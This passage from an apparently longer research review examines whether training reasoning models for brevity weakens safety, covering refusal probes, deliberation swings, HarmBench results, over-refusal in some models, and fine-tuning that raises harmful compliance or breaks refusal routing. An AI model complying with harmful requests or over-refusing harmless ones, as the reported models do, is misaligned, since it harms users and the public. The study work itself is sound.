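| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 44.9% |

In the first experiment, Ri and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden representation as input, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. They used the representation at the first token of the chain of thought, when the model had processed the prompt but written almost nothing. They then tested the probe on prompts not used in training.

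Ri and colleagues measured the probe's performance with AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen refusal than to a randomly chosen compliant response. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95 when tested separately on harmful and harmless prompts. The scores were somewhat higher, from 0.90 to 0.97, when they pooled the two sets, probably because the probe could then also use differences between harmful and harmless prompts.

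A second probe, given only the first word and not the representation behind it, did little better than chance. The signal therefore lies in how the model has processed the prompt. It was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

Ri and colleagues then measured the signal at each point in the trace. They took the squared distance between the average representations of traces that ended in refusal and traces that ended in compliance, and divided it by the spread within each group. This ratio was high at the first token, fell through the body of the trace, and rose again at the end. Five other models, including Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. The dip in the middle agrees with Yan and colleagues' finding that refusal and compliance become harder to tell apart during the reasoning.

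An accurate prediction doesn't prove that the model has already decided. The probe may be detecting features of the prompt that make refusal likely, such as how alarming it is, and the model may still decide during its reasoning. On an even mix of refusals and compliant responses, the probe would also misjudge 12% to 24% of prompts.

Ri and colleagues also acknowledge that some prompts are simple enough for an early decision to be the right one. They cite similar findings on ordinary reasoning problems, where researchers could often read the final answer from early representations when the question was easy, but much less often when it was hard.

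### Whether later reasoning changes the outcome

To see what the written reasoning adds, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut they generated eight final answers and calculated

variance = 4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of the eight answers that were refusals. The result is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if they split evenly. A split of seven to one gives 0.44. If every answer were a coin toss, the average would be 0.875, slightly below 1 because eight tosses rarely split exactly in half.

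The average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace and fell further with later cuts. An average of about 0.2 would result if, for instance, 45% of the cuts gave a seven-to-one split and the rest were unanimous. Ri and colleagues conclude that the opening sets a direction that the later reasoning mostly follows.

The measure compares answers that start from the same cut, so it can miss changes between cuts. If every answer from the 20% cut refused and every answer from the end of the trace complied, the score would be zero at both points. The result also doesn't cover reasoning within the first fifth of the trace. In a 1,000-token trace, the first 200 tokens are enough to describe the request, recall a rule and apply it.

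In the third experiment, Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers to each prompt with thinking and 32 without any, and recorded whether most answers in each group were refusals. The majority outcome was the same with and without thinking for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

Where thinking changed the outcome, it never clearly improved both refusal of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones. With thinking, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. Counting any movement in the right direction as an improvement led to nearly the same conclusion, with Phi-4-Reasoning as a mild exception.

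Ri and colleagues found the same division when they made models answer after only part of their reasoning. In three of the four models, harmful compliance tended to fall and over-refusal tended to rise as more of the reasoning was cut. In gpt-oss-20b, both trends were reversed. Forcing a model to continue past where it would have stopped made little difference.

This accounts for much of the disagreement between the earlier studies. The results in favour of reasoning come from OpenAI's models, and most of those against it come from Qwen3 and models distilled from R1. OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss to recall rules in its chain of thought, while other developers trained their models mainly to solve problems, but Ri and colleagues did not test that explanation. Their over-refusal figures also weaken the evidence on both sides. With extra reasoning, gpt-oss-20b refused more harmful requests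 but also more harmless ones, so it may have become more cautious without getting better at telling them apart. Similarly, the other models complied with fewer harmful requests without thinking, but they also refused more harmless ones.

### Do changes of mind matter?

Models often appear to weigh a request in their reasoning traces, with one sentence leaning towards helping and a later one raising a concern. Ri and colleagues tested whether these shifts affect the answer. They sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. All three models gave the same label to 64% of sentences, and each gave a different label to 1.3%.

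Whenever a trace switched from one stance to the other, the researchers cut it just before and just after the switch and generated 100 final answers from each cut. They counted the switch as meaningful if the share of refusals differed between the two cuts by more than chance would explain.

Only 15–34% of traces contained a swing, and 71–92% of swings had no significant effect on the outcome. About three-quarters of swings happened when the outcome was already locked, meaning that at least 95% of the answers from the first cut agreed. The table converts the averages into counts per 100 traces.

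| Model | Swings | Meaningful swings | Share of swings that were meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 120 | 10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 143 | 19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 66 | 14 | 21% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 9 | 28% |

The traces from gpt-oss-20b showed the fewest apparent changes of position, but a larger share of those changes mattered than for any other model. The amount of visible hesitation in a trace is therefore a poor guide to how much the model deliberates, much like using the number of "waits" to judge useful checking.

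When a swing had a significant effect, it moved the outcome in the direction the text stated in 87–98% of cases. For example, a sentence that raised a concern made refusal more likely. So real deliberation occurs in these models, but it is uncommon. The test also misses small effects, because with 100 answers on each side, a change in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would usually not be significant. A trace could contain several such changes.

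Ri and colleagues tested open models with between about 7 and 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. They also looked only at whether a model refused or complied. Their results therefore can't show whether reasoning determines which details a model leaves out of a partial answer, which is what the phone-tracking question calls for.

Pathmanathan and Huang's results also suggest that the prompt alone does not determine whether a response is safe. They used deliberative alignment to teach six ordinary models from the traces of seven reasoning models, then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. In many cases where a model gave an unsafe response, more than half of its eight responses were safe. This is compatible with Ri and colleagues' results, because the outcome can be settled early in each trace and still differ between traces. The unsafe responses resembled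 the original model's behaviour more closely than the safe ones did, which suggests that the new reasoning had masked that behaviour without replacing it.

### What this implies for shorter reasoning

If a model has effectively decided whether to comply by the first token, cutting the reasoning that follows does little to reduce safety. Ri and colleagues' results suggest that this holds for most of the prompts they used. The early decision may still be unsafe. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts, so a length penalty would have had little effective safety reasoning to remove.

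If training a model to be brief has the same effect as cutting its traces, their experiments also give a rough idea of what to expect. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning should comply with fewer harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones, and gpt-oss-20b should do the opposite. The main change in each model would be in how cautious it is overall, which a study that measured only compliance with harmful requests would miss.

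Training with a length penalty could have effects that cutting a trace short does not, because it changes both the model and the opening of its trace. Since the first fifth of a trace strongly influences the outcome, a penalty that changed how a model begins could matter more than one that removed everything after the beginning.

A length penalty could also make deliberation harder to teach. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that appears in the rollouts, and there are only 9 to 19 meaningful swings per 100 traces, or an average of about 1.5 to 3 in a group of 16 rollouts. Ri and colleagues see these rare cases as a possible starting point for training that rewards real deliberation. Applying a length penalty before that training might leave too few of them to reinforce.

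The risk is greatest when the harm isn't visible in the request. In OpenAI's example, the model had no grounds for refusing until it had decoded the message. A length penalty would tend to preserve the decoding, because the model also needed it to answer. The rule check that followed would be easier to drop, because it contributed nothing to an answer. A model trained with the penalty could then decode a harmful request and comply with it.

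## How models trained for brevity respond to harmful requests

To learn how training for brevity affects safety, researchers have to send harmful requests to models trained this way and compare their responses with those of a suitable baseline. In one study that did this, a Qwen3 model became clearly less safe. In another, three models refused about as often as before, though the way they refused changed.

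### A ten-point drop in one model

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested 21 shortened versions of six reasoning models. Some were made by reinforcement learning with length in the reward, and others by merging the weights of two models or adding "Be concise." to the prompt. They compared each version with its original model, using the same settings and one response per prompt.

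Zeng and colleagues' main safety test was HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for unsafe content, labelled each response safe or unsafe. The second test, AgentHarm, has 176 harmful tasks that take several steps and give the model tools to use. GPT-4o-mini scored how much of each task the model completed. They report AgentHarm results only for Qwen3-8B and its versions trained for brevity, because smaller models often lack the skill to do the tasks and score near zero.

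The evaluation also covered knowledge in 29 languages (MMLU-ProX) and whether a model admits that a supplied text doesn't answer a question (FaithEval). The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B and two versions trained with the L1 method, which rewards a model for matching or staying within a requested length.

| Measure | Original | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench responses judged safe | 68.8% | 58.8% | 58.0% |
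| AgentHarm harmful task completion | 55.5% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| MMLU-ProX accuracy | 65.9% | 68.2% | 67.2% |
| FaithEval unanswerable questions recognised | 75.8% | 79.0% | 76.2% |

With L1, both safety measures got worse, while the other two measures, including accuracy, improved. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the decline in safety.

The HarmBench drop is too large to be a likely accident of sampling. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n prompts is

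√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard errors are 2.3 percentage points for the original model and 2.5 for L1-Exact, so the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points. The ten-point drop is about three times that. The calculation treats the two sets of responses as independent, although both models answered the same 400 requests. A paired comparison would probably give a smaller standard error.

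The AgentHarm result is much weaker. With 176 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 5.2 points, so the rise of 6.2 points is only 1.2 standard errors. The scores must include partial credit, because 55.5% of 176 is not a whole number of tasks, and this would make the true standard error somewhat smaller. But the 176 tasks are 44 tasks in four variants each, and the standard error would double if the variants of a task always succeeded or failed together. L1-Max's similar score adds little evidence, because under the published recipe L1-Max is L1-Exact with further training.

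The automatic judge, Llama Guard, is another possible source of error. Zeng and colleagues had people label 513 of the responses it had judged, and their labels matched its own on 463 (90%). Llama Guard had labelled 30 of the 318 safe responses unsafe and 20 of the 195 unsafe responses safe. If it made mistakes at those rates on both models, a true gap of about 12.5 points between them would appear as 10. However, the audit isn't broken down by model, so we can't tell whether Llama Guard's error rates were different for L1's shorter responses.

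### Length alone doesn't explain the drop

L1-Exact cut Qwen3-8B's average output on HarmBench by only 19%, from 682 tokens to 553. On the multilingual test, it cut output by 41%, and accuracy went up. Other models trained for brevity shortened their HarmBench output by far more and did better.

| Starting model | Method | Average tokens on HarmBench | Responses judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | L1-Exact | 655 → 643 (−2%) | 21.5% → 20.3% |
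| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | L1-Exact | 738 → 633 (−14%) | 30.5% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | L1-Exact | 682 → 553 (−19%) | 68.8% → 58.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | TokenSkip | 682 → 500 (−27%) | 68.8% → 65.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | "Be concise." in the prompt | 682 → 880 (+29%) | 68.8% → 63.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | O1-Pruner | 1,718 → 847 (−51%) | 64.2% → 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Merging (average) | 1,378 → 224 (−84%) | 71.5% → 75.2% |
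| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Merging (TA) | 1,378 → 438 (−68%) | 71.5% → 75.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Merging (TIES) | 1,378 → 439 (−68%) | 71.5% → 64.0% |

The two merged models in the last rows wrote almost exactly the same amount, but one's rate of safe responses was 11 percentage points higher. The safer model scored 35.1% on the multilingual test and the other scored 66.1%, so the two merging recipes changed much more than length. On Qwen3-8B, TokenSkip, which removes individual tokens from the reasoning, produced output about as long as L1-Max's (500 tokens against 505), but 65.3% of TokenSkip's responses were safe, compared with 58.0% of L1-Max's.

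Instructing Qwen3-8B to be concise lengthened its output on HarmBench by 29%, but the share of safe responses still fell by 5.8 points. On AgentHarm, the same instruction lowered harmful task completion slightly, from 55.5% to 52.0%.

Safety fell in 15 of the 21 shortened versions, stayed the same in one and rose in five. Only six of the drops exceed two standard errors, but chance alone would produce about one change that large, up or down, in 21 comparisons, so some methods of shortening probably do reduce safety. The amount of text a method removes is a poor guide to whether it reduces safety, because the correlation between the percentage change in output length and the change in safe responses is almost exactly zero.

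The QwQ-32B result deserves more attention than its label suggests. Zeng and colleagues class the method as pruning, a word that usually means deleting weights from a network. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, pruned only the reasoning. They sampled solutions to mathematics problems from the original model and then fine-tuned its last 48 layers with this reward:

R = (L_ref ÷ L − 1) + λ × (correct − A_ref)

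L is the length of a solution, L_ref is the original model's average length on that problem, and A_ref is that model's accuracy on the same problem. The constant λ sets the weight given to accuracy. A solution half the average length gains 1 point from the first term, and one twice the average length loses 0.5. The first term applies to both correct and wrong answers.

After training, average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 88.2% to 89.3%, and solutions became about a third shorter. But the share of safe responses on HarmBench fell by ten percentage points, again about three standard errors. So two of the clearest drops in safety, in Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B-Preview, followed reinforcement-style training on mathematics that included length in the reward.

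Zeng and colleagues also combine safety and length into a single efficiency score, which makes the QwQ-32B result look like a small gain. The score multiplies the square of the safety ratio by the square root of the length ratio:

E = (54.2 ÷ 64.2)² × √(1,718 ÷ 847) ≈ 0.71 × 1.42 ≈ 1.02

A score above 1 counts as a net benefit. The formula lets shorter output offset an increase in harmful responses, which few developers would accept as fair. The paper recommends reporting the raw changes alongside the score.

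L1 changed safety by less than two points in the smaller models, well within sampling error. Their safety had less room to fall, because the original models already gave unsafe responses to roughly 70–80% of the requests. L1 did lower DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview's score on a different benchmark, FaithEval, from 51.0% to 34.6%.

### Refusals are short

Output length on harmful requests is hard to interpret because it depends on whether the model refuses or complies. A refusal may take a few sentences, while a compliant answer can be a page of instructions. A model that refuses more often therefore writes less on average, even if its reasoning hasn't changed. The invented figures below cover 100 harmful requests and assume that every refusal takes 400 tokens and every compliant response takes 1,300, including reasoning.

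| | Refusals | Compliant responses | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69 | 31 | 679 |
| Same model, more willing to comply | 59 | 41 | 769 |
| Same model, more willing to refuse | 82 | 18 | 562 |

In the last row, average output falls by 17% even though neither refusals nor compliant responses got shorter. A reader who saw only the averages might think that training had both shortened the reasoning and made the model safer.

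For Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the 19% fall in average length understates how much individual responses shrank, because L1 also made the model comply more often, which should have lengthened its output. With the invented lengths above, ten extra compliant responses would have raised the average to 769 tokens, so every response would have to be about 28% shorter to bring the average down to 553.

The near-zero correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. If shorter reasoning did make models less safe, short refusals would hide part of the effect, because safer models refuse more often and would therefore appear more compressed. Zeng and colleagues report only one average length per model and test. Separate averages for refusals and compliant responses would remove most of the problem, as would separate counts for reasoning and answers.

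Short refusals also complicate the comparisons between models with equal average output. Of the two merged models that averaged about 438 tokens, the safer one presumably refused more often, so its compliant responses or its reasoning may have been longer than the other's. Still, these comparisons show that a developer can't estimate the damage to safety from average length.

Zeng and colleagues also did not test for over-refusal. Some of the versions that improved on HarmBench may simply have become more cautious, including one they trained themselves, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which reached 82.2%. The other two benchmarks would detect a model that refused everything, but not one that refused harmless questions containing an alarming word.

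### More terse refusals, little change in compliance

The two researchers who applied Arora and Zanette's reward to Qwen3-4B also measured refusals. They compared models trained with a length penalty (α = 0.4) to models given the same mathematics training without one, which isolates the penalty's effect better. They tested Qwen3-4B, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-8B and the 7-billion-parameter model that Arora and Zanette had trained.

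Each model received 2,500 prompts about fraud and deception from SALAD-Bench, a public benchmark for AI safety. A language model sorted the responses into four groups: full compliance, compliance with caveats, refusal with an explanation, and terse refusal. The researchers expected the length penalty to increase both terse refusals and full compliance, since those are the simplest ways to respond.

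Only the first prediction held. Terse refusals became more common in all three models.

| Model | Approximate rise in terse refusals | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5 points | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8 points | 7.1 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 3 points | 2.4 |

Explained refusals became less common. The two kinds of compliance changed only slightly, and in different directions in different models. With 2,500 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two models is at most 1.4 points. A ten-point rise in compliance, like the one L1 produced in Qwen3-8B, would have been at least seven standard errors, so the test would almost certainly have detected it.

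A model that refuses tersely may have deliberated less and still made the right decision. If someone asks for a letter to trick pensioners out of their savings, the model can recognise the harm from the request itself. Ri and colleagues could usually predict whether a model would refuse from its internal state before it wrote any reasoning. A model whose decision is predictable this early can leave out the explanation without changing that decision.

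The models may have deliberated as long as before and shortened only their refusals. The penalty also counted the final answer's tokens, so a model could save tokens by writing "I can't help with that" instead of a paragraph of reasons. The four groups describe answers, so they can't be used to tell whether a model did this or stopped thinking about the request.

Users still lose useful information when a model refuses without explaining why. A person who asks how a phishing email works might be planning a fraud or a training course for colleagues. If the model explains its refusal, it can identify the problematic part of the request and offer to help the trainer spot such emails. After a terse refusal, the trainer has to guess what wording the model would accept. A safe-or-unsafe classifier like Llama Guard would normally score both refusals the same.

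These prompts all came from categories of harmful request, so the results don't show whether quick refusals also spread to innocent questions about scams.

### Why the results might differ

The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | L1 training on Qwen3-8B | Correct-only penalty on Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward favoured | Matching a requested length, or staying under it | Right answers shorter than the model's other right answers |
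| Amount of training | 820 steps with 40,000 problems, if it followed the published recipe | About 100 steps with 2,400 problems |
| Comparison | The untouched original | The same training without a penalty |
| Harmful prompts | 400 varied requests and 176 agent tasks | 2,500 fraud and deception prompts |
| Judge | Safe-or-unsafe classifier, checked against people on a sample | Language model with four categories |

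The two studies found similar results for the one starting model they share. Zeng and colleagues tested an L1 version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the share of safe responses fell by only 1.5 points. The other study tested Arora and Zanette's version of the same model and found little change in compliance. The conflict is between the results for Qwen3-8B, which became less safe, and the smaller Qwen3-4B, which did not. Qwen3-4B gave terse refusals to about half the fraud prompts, so its safety could have fallen substantially.

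The amount of training could plausibly explain the difference, since L1's published recipe has about eight times as many steps as the Qwen3-4B training. The Qwen3-4B researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation, and included a term that discourages large departures from the model's original behaviour. Both choices limit how much a model changes outside the training task. The length penalty was still strong enough to cut output to about 15% of its original length in the most compressed runs.

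L1's baseline had none of the extra mathematics training, so the ten-point drop could come from the length reward, the mathematics training or both. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with checked answers left harmfulness essentially unchanged in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is some evidence that the mathematics training alone did not cause the drop. However, that reinforcement learning included a term to keep the model close to its original behaviour, so the finding may not apply to training with a weaker term.

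A better baseline exists for the smallest L1 model. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second copy of DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview with the same 4,000-token context limit but no length targets, to compare accuracy fairly. Running HarmBench on that copy would separate the effect of the length reward from that of the rest of the training. However, L1 barely changed safety at that size, and the paper doesn't describe a similar baseline for Qwen3-8B, where the drop occurred.

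The safety prompts were also unfamiliar to the L1 models, because every problem in their training had come with a requested length. Zeng and colleagues used the same prompt format for each shortened model and its baseline, so the L1 models probably received no such request. Their responses may therefore differ from those of a deployed model that gets a length with every prompt. Nobody has reported whether asking an L1 model for 500 tokens or 3,000 changes how often it complies with harmful requests. This would be a simple test of whether length itself matters, because the weights would stay the same.

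Differences in the prompts may also explain part of the gap. HarmBench covers many kinds of harm, and a loss concentrated in areas other than fraud would not appear in the second study. Zeng and colleagues don't report their results by category.

Most of these prompts also seem to state the harm fairly openly. Qwen3-8B gave unsafe responses to 31% of the HarmBench requests but complied with 87% of the mostly disguised prompts that Ri and colleagues used. A model can respond safely to every open request and still miss harm that it has to infer. When Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, both gave safe responses every time the harmful request appeared whole in a long text, but they were less reliable when they had to assemble the request from scattered fragments. Neither brevity study would detect a loss limited to requests of the second kind.

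There is little evidence on larger models. The largest in either study, QwQ-32B-Preview, was tested in one shortened version, with one response to each of 400 prompts. Papers that introduce new ways to shorten reasoning don't always measure the effect on safety. *SLAT* (2026), for example, penalises long, predictable stretches of reasoning during training and leaves the effect on resistance to attacks for later work. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers at Argonne National Laboratory trained an L1 model on harmful requests, but they added a safety reward, so their results can't isolate the effect of length training.

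### The missing count of policy recall

The two studies counted unsafe answers, completed tasks and kinds of refusal, but neither checked the reasoning traces for safety deliberation, such as an assessment of a request's harm or a mention of a rule. Zeng and colleagues suggest that training may have removed room for such reflection or overwritten earlier safety training, but they tested neither idea.

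*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models on traces that first work out what the user wants, then assess whether the request is harmful, and then reason further based on that assessment. Leaving the harm assessment out of the training traces reduced safety substantially, which is some evidence that this step matters when a model learns to reason about safety.

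That experiment removed the assessment step from a model's training examples. A length penalty is applied to a model that may already have learned to write the assessment, and such a model might keep making the same decision after it stops writing the assessment down. The experiment shows that the step is useful to teach, but not that a trained model still needs to write it down.

Aggarwal and Welleck counted common reasoning words in L1's outputs on mathematics problems at two requested lengths and adjusted for the amount of text. Words of self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in outputs of 4,096 tokens as in outputs of 512. L1-Exact's responses on HarmBench averaged 553 tokens, near the short end of that range, but nobody has shown that safety deliberation also becomes less frequent in shorter outputs. Researchers could adapt the mathematics comparison to test this.

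A similar count for safety would need labels for whole sentences, because a model can recall a rule without using any particular word. It would also need to separate requests by outcome. If the shortened model omits the harm assessment mainly on requests it still refuses, the assessment was probably unnecessary for those decisions. If the omissions are concentrated among requests that the original model refused and the shortened model fulfils, lost deliberation is a much more likely cause of the change. On HarmBench, there must be at least 40 requests that Qwen3-8B refused and its L1-Exact version fulfilled, few enough for people to read every pair of traces.

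## Whether skipping checks in mathematics carries over to safety

Developers usually train models with length penalties on mathematics, where no request is harmful. If a model then complies with harmful requests more often, as Qwen3-8B did after L1 training, something it learned on mathematics must have changed how it handles them.

Skipping checks in mathematics could plausibly carry over to safety reasoning because a language model uses the same weights for every task. The cause matters to developers because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

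### Three explanations

One possibility is that the length penalty teaches the model to write less on every task, so it also leaves out the sentences in which it used to assess a request. In that case, the model could still judge the request correctly if it wrote the assessment out.

Skipping checks could also carry over as a general habit of low effort. Over thousands of problems, the model learns that quick answers that look right score best, and it then handles risky requests the same way. It accepts its first interpretation, perhaps that the user wants a tutorial, and starts writing one.

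The last possible explanation is that any further training changes the model, and some of the changes may affect the weights that produce refusals. In that case length would not matter, and training on long answers could do just as much damage.

| Explanation | Safety should fall most when | Safety should recover when |
|---|---|---|
| Lost text | The model has to work out that a request is harmful, and no longer writes that step | The model reasons at its former length |
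| Low-effort habit | Training shows or rewards shortcuts, whatever the length | The prompt tells the model to work carefully |
| Disturbed weights | Training moves the model far from its original state, whatever the text | A constraint or a few safety examples restore the internal path to refusal |

More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model. The spelling test described earlier fits the habit explanation, since the penalised Qwen3-4B went back to checking every word when told to go step by step. But that test involved counting spelling errors, and the result may not hold when a model is deciding whether to help with a fraud.

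### Training on careless reasoning

Yan and colleagues came closest to testing the habit explanation directly. They took long, model-written solutions to GSM8K word problems and had GPT-4o-mini produce two versions, one with effort-minimising reasoning added and one with it removed. Both versions kept the final answers and were similar in length.

The added reasoning followed three patterns: confirming a first idea without re-evaluating it, relying on familiar rules of thumb, and doing only part of what the instructions asked. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each set and sent them the 300 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. The models were four dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and four mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. The table gives the change in harmful compliance from the original model, in percentage points.

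| Model | Type | After clean traces | After shortcut traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | −5.7 | +22.2 | 27.9 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | Dense | −6.8 | +21.3 | 28.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Dense | +0.3 | +7.7 | 7.4 |
| OLMo2-1B | Dense | +1.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | −2.1 | +21.1 | 23.1 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | Mixture of experts | −0.7 | +5.7 | 6.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mixture of experts | +29.2 | +36.0 | 6.8 |
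| OLMoE-7x1B | Mixture of experts | −0.7 | +4.6 | 5.4 |

Training on the shortcut traces raised harmful compliance by an average of 12.9 points in the dense models and 16.8 in the mixture-of-experts models. Training on the clean traces lowered it by 2.9 points in the dense models and raised it by 6.4 in the mixture-of-experts models. Both sets had the same questions and final answers and were about the same length, so the difference must come from the content of the reasoning rather than from a general effect of training on refusal.

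The averages depend heavily on three models, Qwen3-4B, Phi3.5-Mini and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which account for about three-quarters of the total difference. The average difference in the other five is only about 5 points, and the standard error of a difference on 300 requests can be as large as 4 points. OLMo2-1B shows no difference. Mixtral's compliance rose by 29 points even after training on clean traces, so about four-fifths of its increase was unrelated to the added shortcuts. Disturbed weights look like the better explanation for Mixtral.

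However, the paper classes only two of the eight models as reasoning models, the two Qwen3 models, and both show a large gap. They are also the most relevant to length penalties.

Yan and colleagues checked whether a superficial feature of the writing could explain the result. They divided the training examples by sentence complexity, use of connecting words, share of long words and total length, then repeated the training on each part. The gap between shortcut and clean traces stayed at 21 to 29 points, so none of these features seems to cause it.

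### A copying task as a control

In another test, Yan and colleagues kept the GSM8K stories but replaced the questions with ones that a model could answer by copying a phrase. For example, in a story about a girl who sells hair clips to her friends, they changed the question from how many she sold to what she sold.

Fine-tuning on the copying questions changed harmful compliance by an average of −0.05 points, compared with +5.27 for the original questions and their worked solutions. The average is near zero because large changes offset each other. Compliance fell in six models but rose by 7.2 points in Mistral-7B and 13.3 in Mixtral, so in those two models, merely copying text from school mathematics problems caused much of the increase in harmful compliance.

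The comparison within each model is more persuasive. All eight models complied more often after training on the reasoning version than on the copying version, by between 3.3 and 10.9 points. But a worked solution usually takes several lines and a copied answer is one short sentence, so the reasoning version gave each model more text to learn from and probably changed its weights more. That larger change could itself explain the higher compliance.

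The effect also occurs outside mathematics. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the four dense models on logic puzzles about invented creatures, average compliance rose by 5.8 points on HEx-PHI and by 10 to 11 points on two other sets of harmful requests. Training on multi-step common-sense reasoning questions raised average compliance on HEx-PHI by 3.1 points.

### How much this says about length penalties

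A length penalty trains a model on its own responses, whereas Yan and colleagues trained on text that one language model had written and another had edited. They also didn't shorten the text. Their experiment shows what a model can learn when it is trained on careless reasoning, but it doesn't show that a length penalty produces such reasoning.

The edits also did much more than remove checks. GPT-4o-mini was prompted to introduce "misbehavior", with examples such as vague justification, overconfidence and rationalising after the fact. The categories behind the three patterns include inventing steps and trying to game an evaluation. A model that stops recomputing a product under a length penalty has learned to skip a step, but it has not been trained to make up a reason.

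That matters because of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Yan and colleagues distinguish their result from this effect because their traces contain nothing harmful and reach the right answers. Still, inventing a justification in a trace is mildly bad behaviour, and this may explain part of the rise in compliance.

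GPT-4o-mini produced the clean traces following a prompt to remove hedging, but some hedging is self-checking. In the paper's example, a cyclist rides for four hours, rests, then rides for six more. The model checked whether the rest affected the distance travelled and correctly decided that it didn't, but GPT-4o-mini flagged this passage as rationalisation. If GPT-4o-mini removed many such passages, the clean traces may contain fewer visible checks than the shortcut traces, even though the models trained on them were safer.

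The experiment is good evidence that careless reasoning can spread from mathematics to safety, at least in some models, but much weaker evidence that the habit of skipping checks can spread in the same way.

Confirming a first idea without re-evaluating it is the pattern closest to a skipped check, but the fine-tuning data mixed all three patterns, so it can't isolate the effect of this one. The earlier experiment tested each pattern separately by inserting a sentence before the answer that committed the model to it. In Mistral-7B, each of the three sentences raised compliance by 19 to 27 points compared with a sentence that discouraged the same pattern. In the two Qwen3 models, the difference ranged from a 7-point fall to a 5-point rise. The experiment gives no sign that any single pattern reliably makes a reasoning model less safe, though inserting one sentence is a far weaker treatment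 than fine-tuning.

### Neurons that serve both refusal and mathematics

To explain why training on mathematics would affect refusal, Yan and colleagues looked for neurons involved in both. They paired each harmful request with a copy that stated a malicious purpose, such as using the information to commit a crime. Models refuse these explicit versions far more often. Qwen3-4B, for example, complied with 23% of the original requests and 5% of the explicit ones. They labelled as safety-critical the neurons whose activity rose most consistently from the original to the explicit version.

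Setting these neurons to zero raised harmful compliance by an average of 13.3 points, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.2. Zeroing these neurons also reduced accuracy in mathematics by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for random neurons. The neurons that support refusal therefore also support mathematics, or something that both depend on.

Yan and colleagues then devised a measure of how far training trades one ability for the other:

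RAS = 2 × s × m ÷ (s + m)

Here s measures how much the neurons' activity shrinks on harmful requests, and m measures how much it grows on mathematics problems. RAS, short for reciprocal activation shift, is high only if both are high. If s and m are both 0.5, RAS is 0.5, but if s is 0.1 and m is 0.9, RAS is only 0.18.

In all four dense models, RAS was higher after training on shortcut traces than after training on clean ones. Across eight checkpoints saved while Qwen3-4B trained on GSM8K, RAS had a correlation of 0.89 with the change in harmful compliance. The correlation averaged 0.65 over the four dense models and was only 0.30 for Phi3.5-Mini. The checkpoints came from successive points in training, and any two quantities that grow steadily during training will correlate, even if neither causes the other.

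The neuron results show that training on mathematics disturbs neurons that refusal needs, and that shortcut traces disturb them more than clean traces do. In Qwen3-4B, clean traces caused 28% less shrinkage on harmful requests and 43% less growth on mathematics. These results do not favour the habit explanation over disturbed weights, because the shortcut traces may have been less like the model's usual writing, so that learning them required larger changes throughout.

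### Harmless training that weakens refusal

Safety-trained models can stop refusing most harmful requests after very little training, even on text with no shortcuts or mathematics. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned such models on 100 harmless examples. Models that had refused nearly every harmful request then complied with up to 85.7% of them. Accuracy on science questions dropped by only about 10%.

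The choice of harmless examples made little difference. Examples selected because they pushed the weights against safety training did about as much damage as random examples, and so did examples selected because they didn't push the weights that way. The examples were ordinary instruction-following data, so they are very unlikely to have taught a habit of skipping safety checks.

To find out what had changed, Guo and colleagues read the model's internal state after each layer as if the model were about to produce a word from it. In the damaged model, the signal for refusal words still strengthened through the later layers, but the signal for compliance words now rose earlier and ended up higher. The model still had the information it needed to refuse, but that information no longer determined the output.

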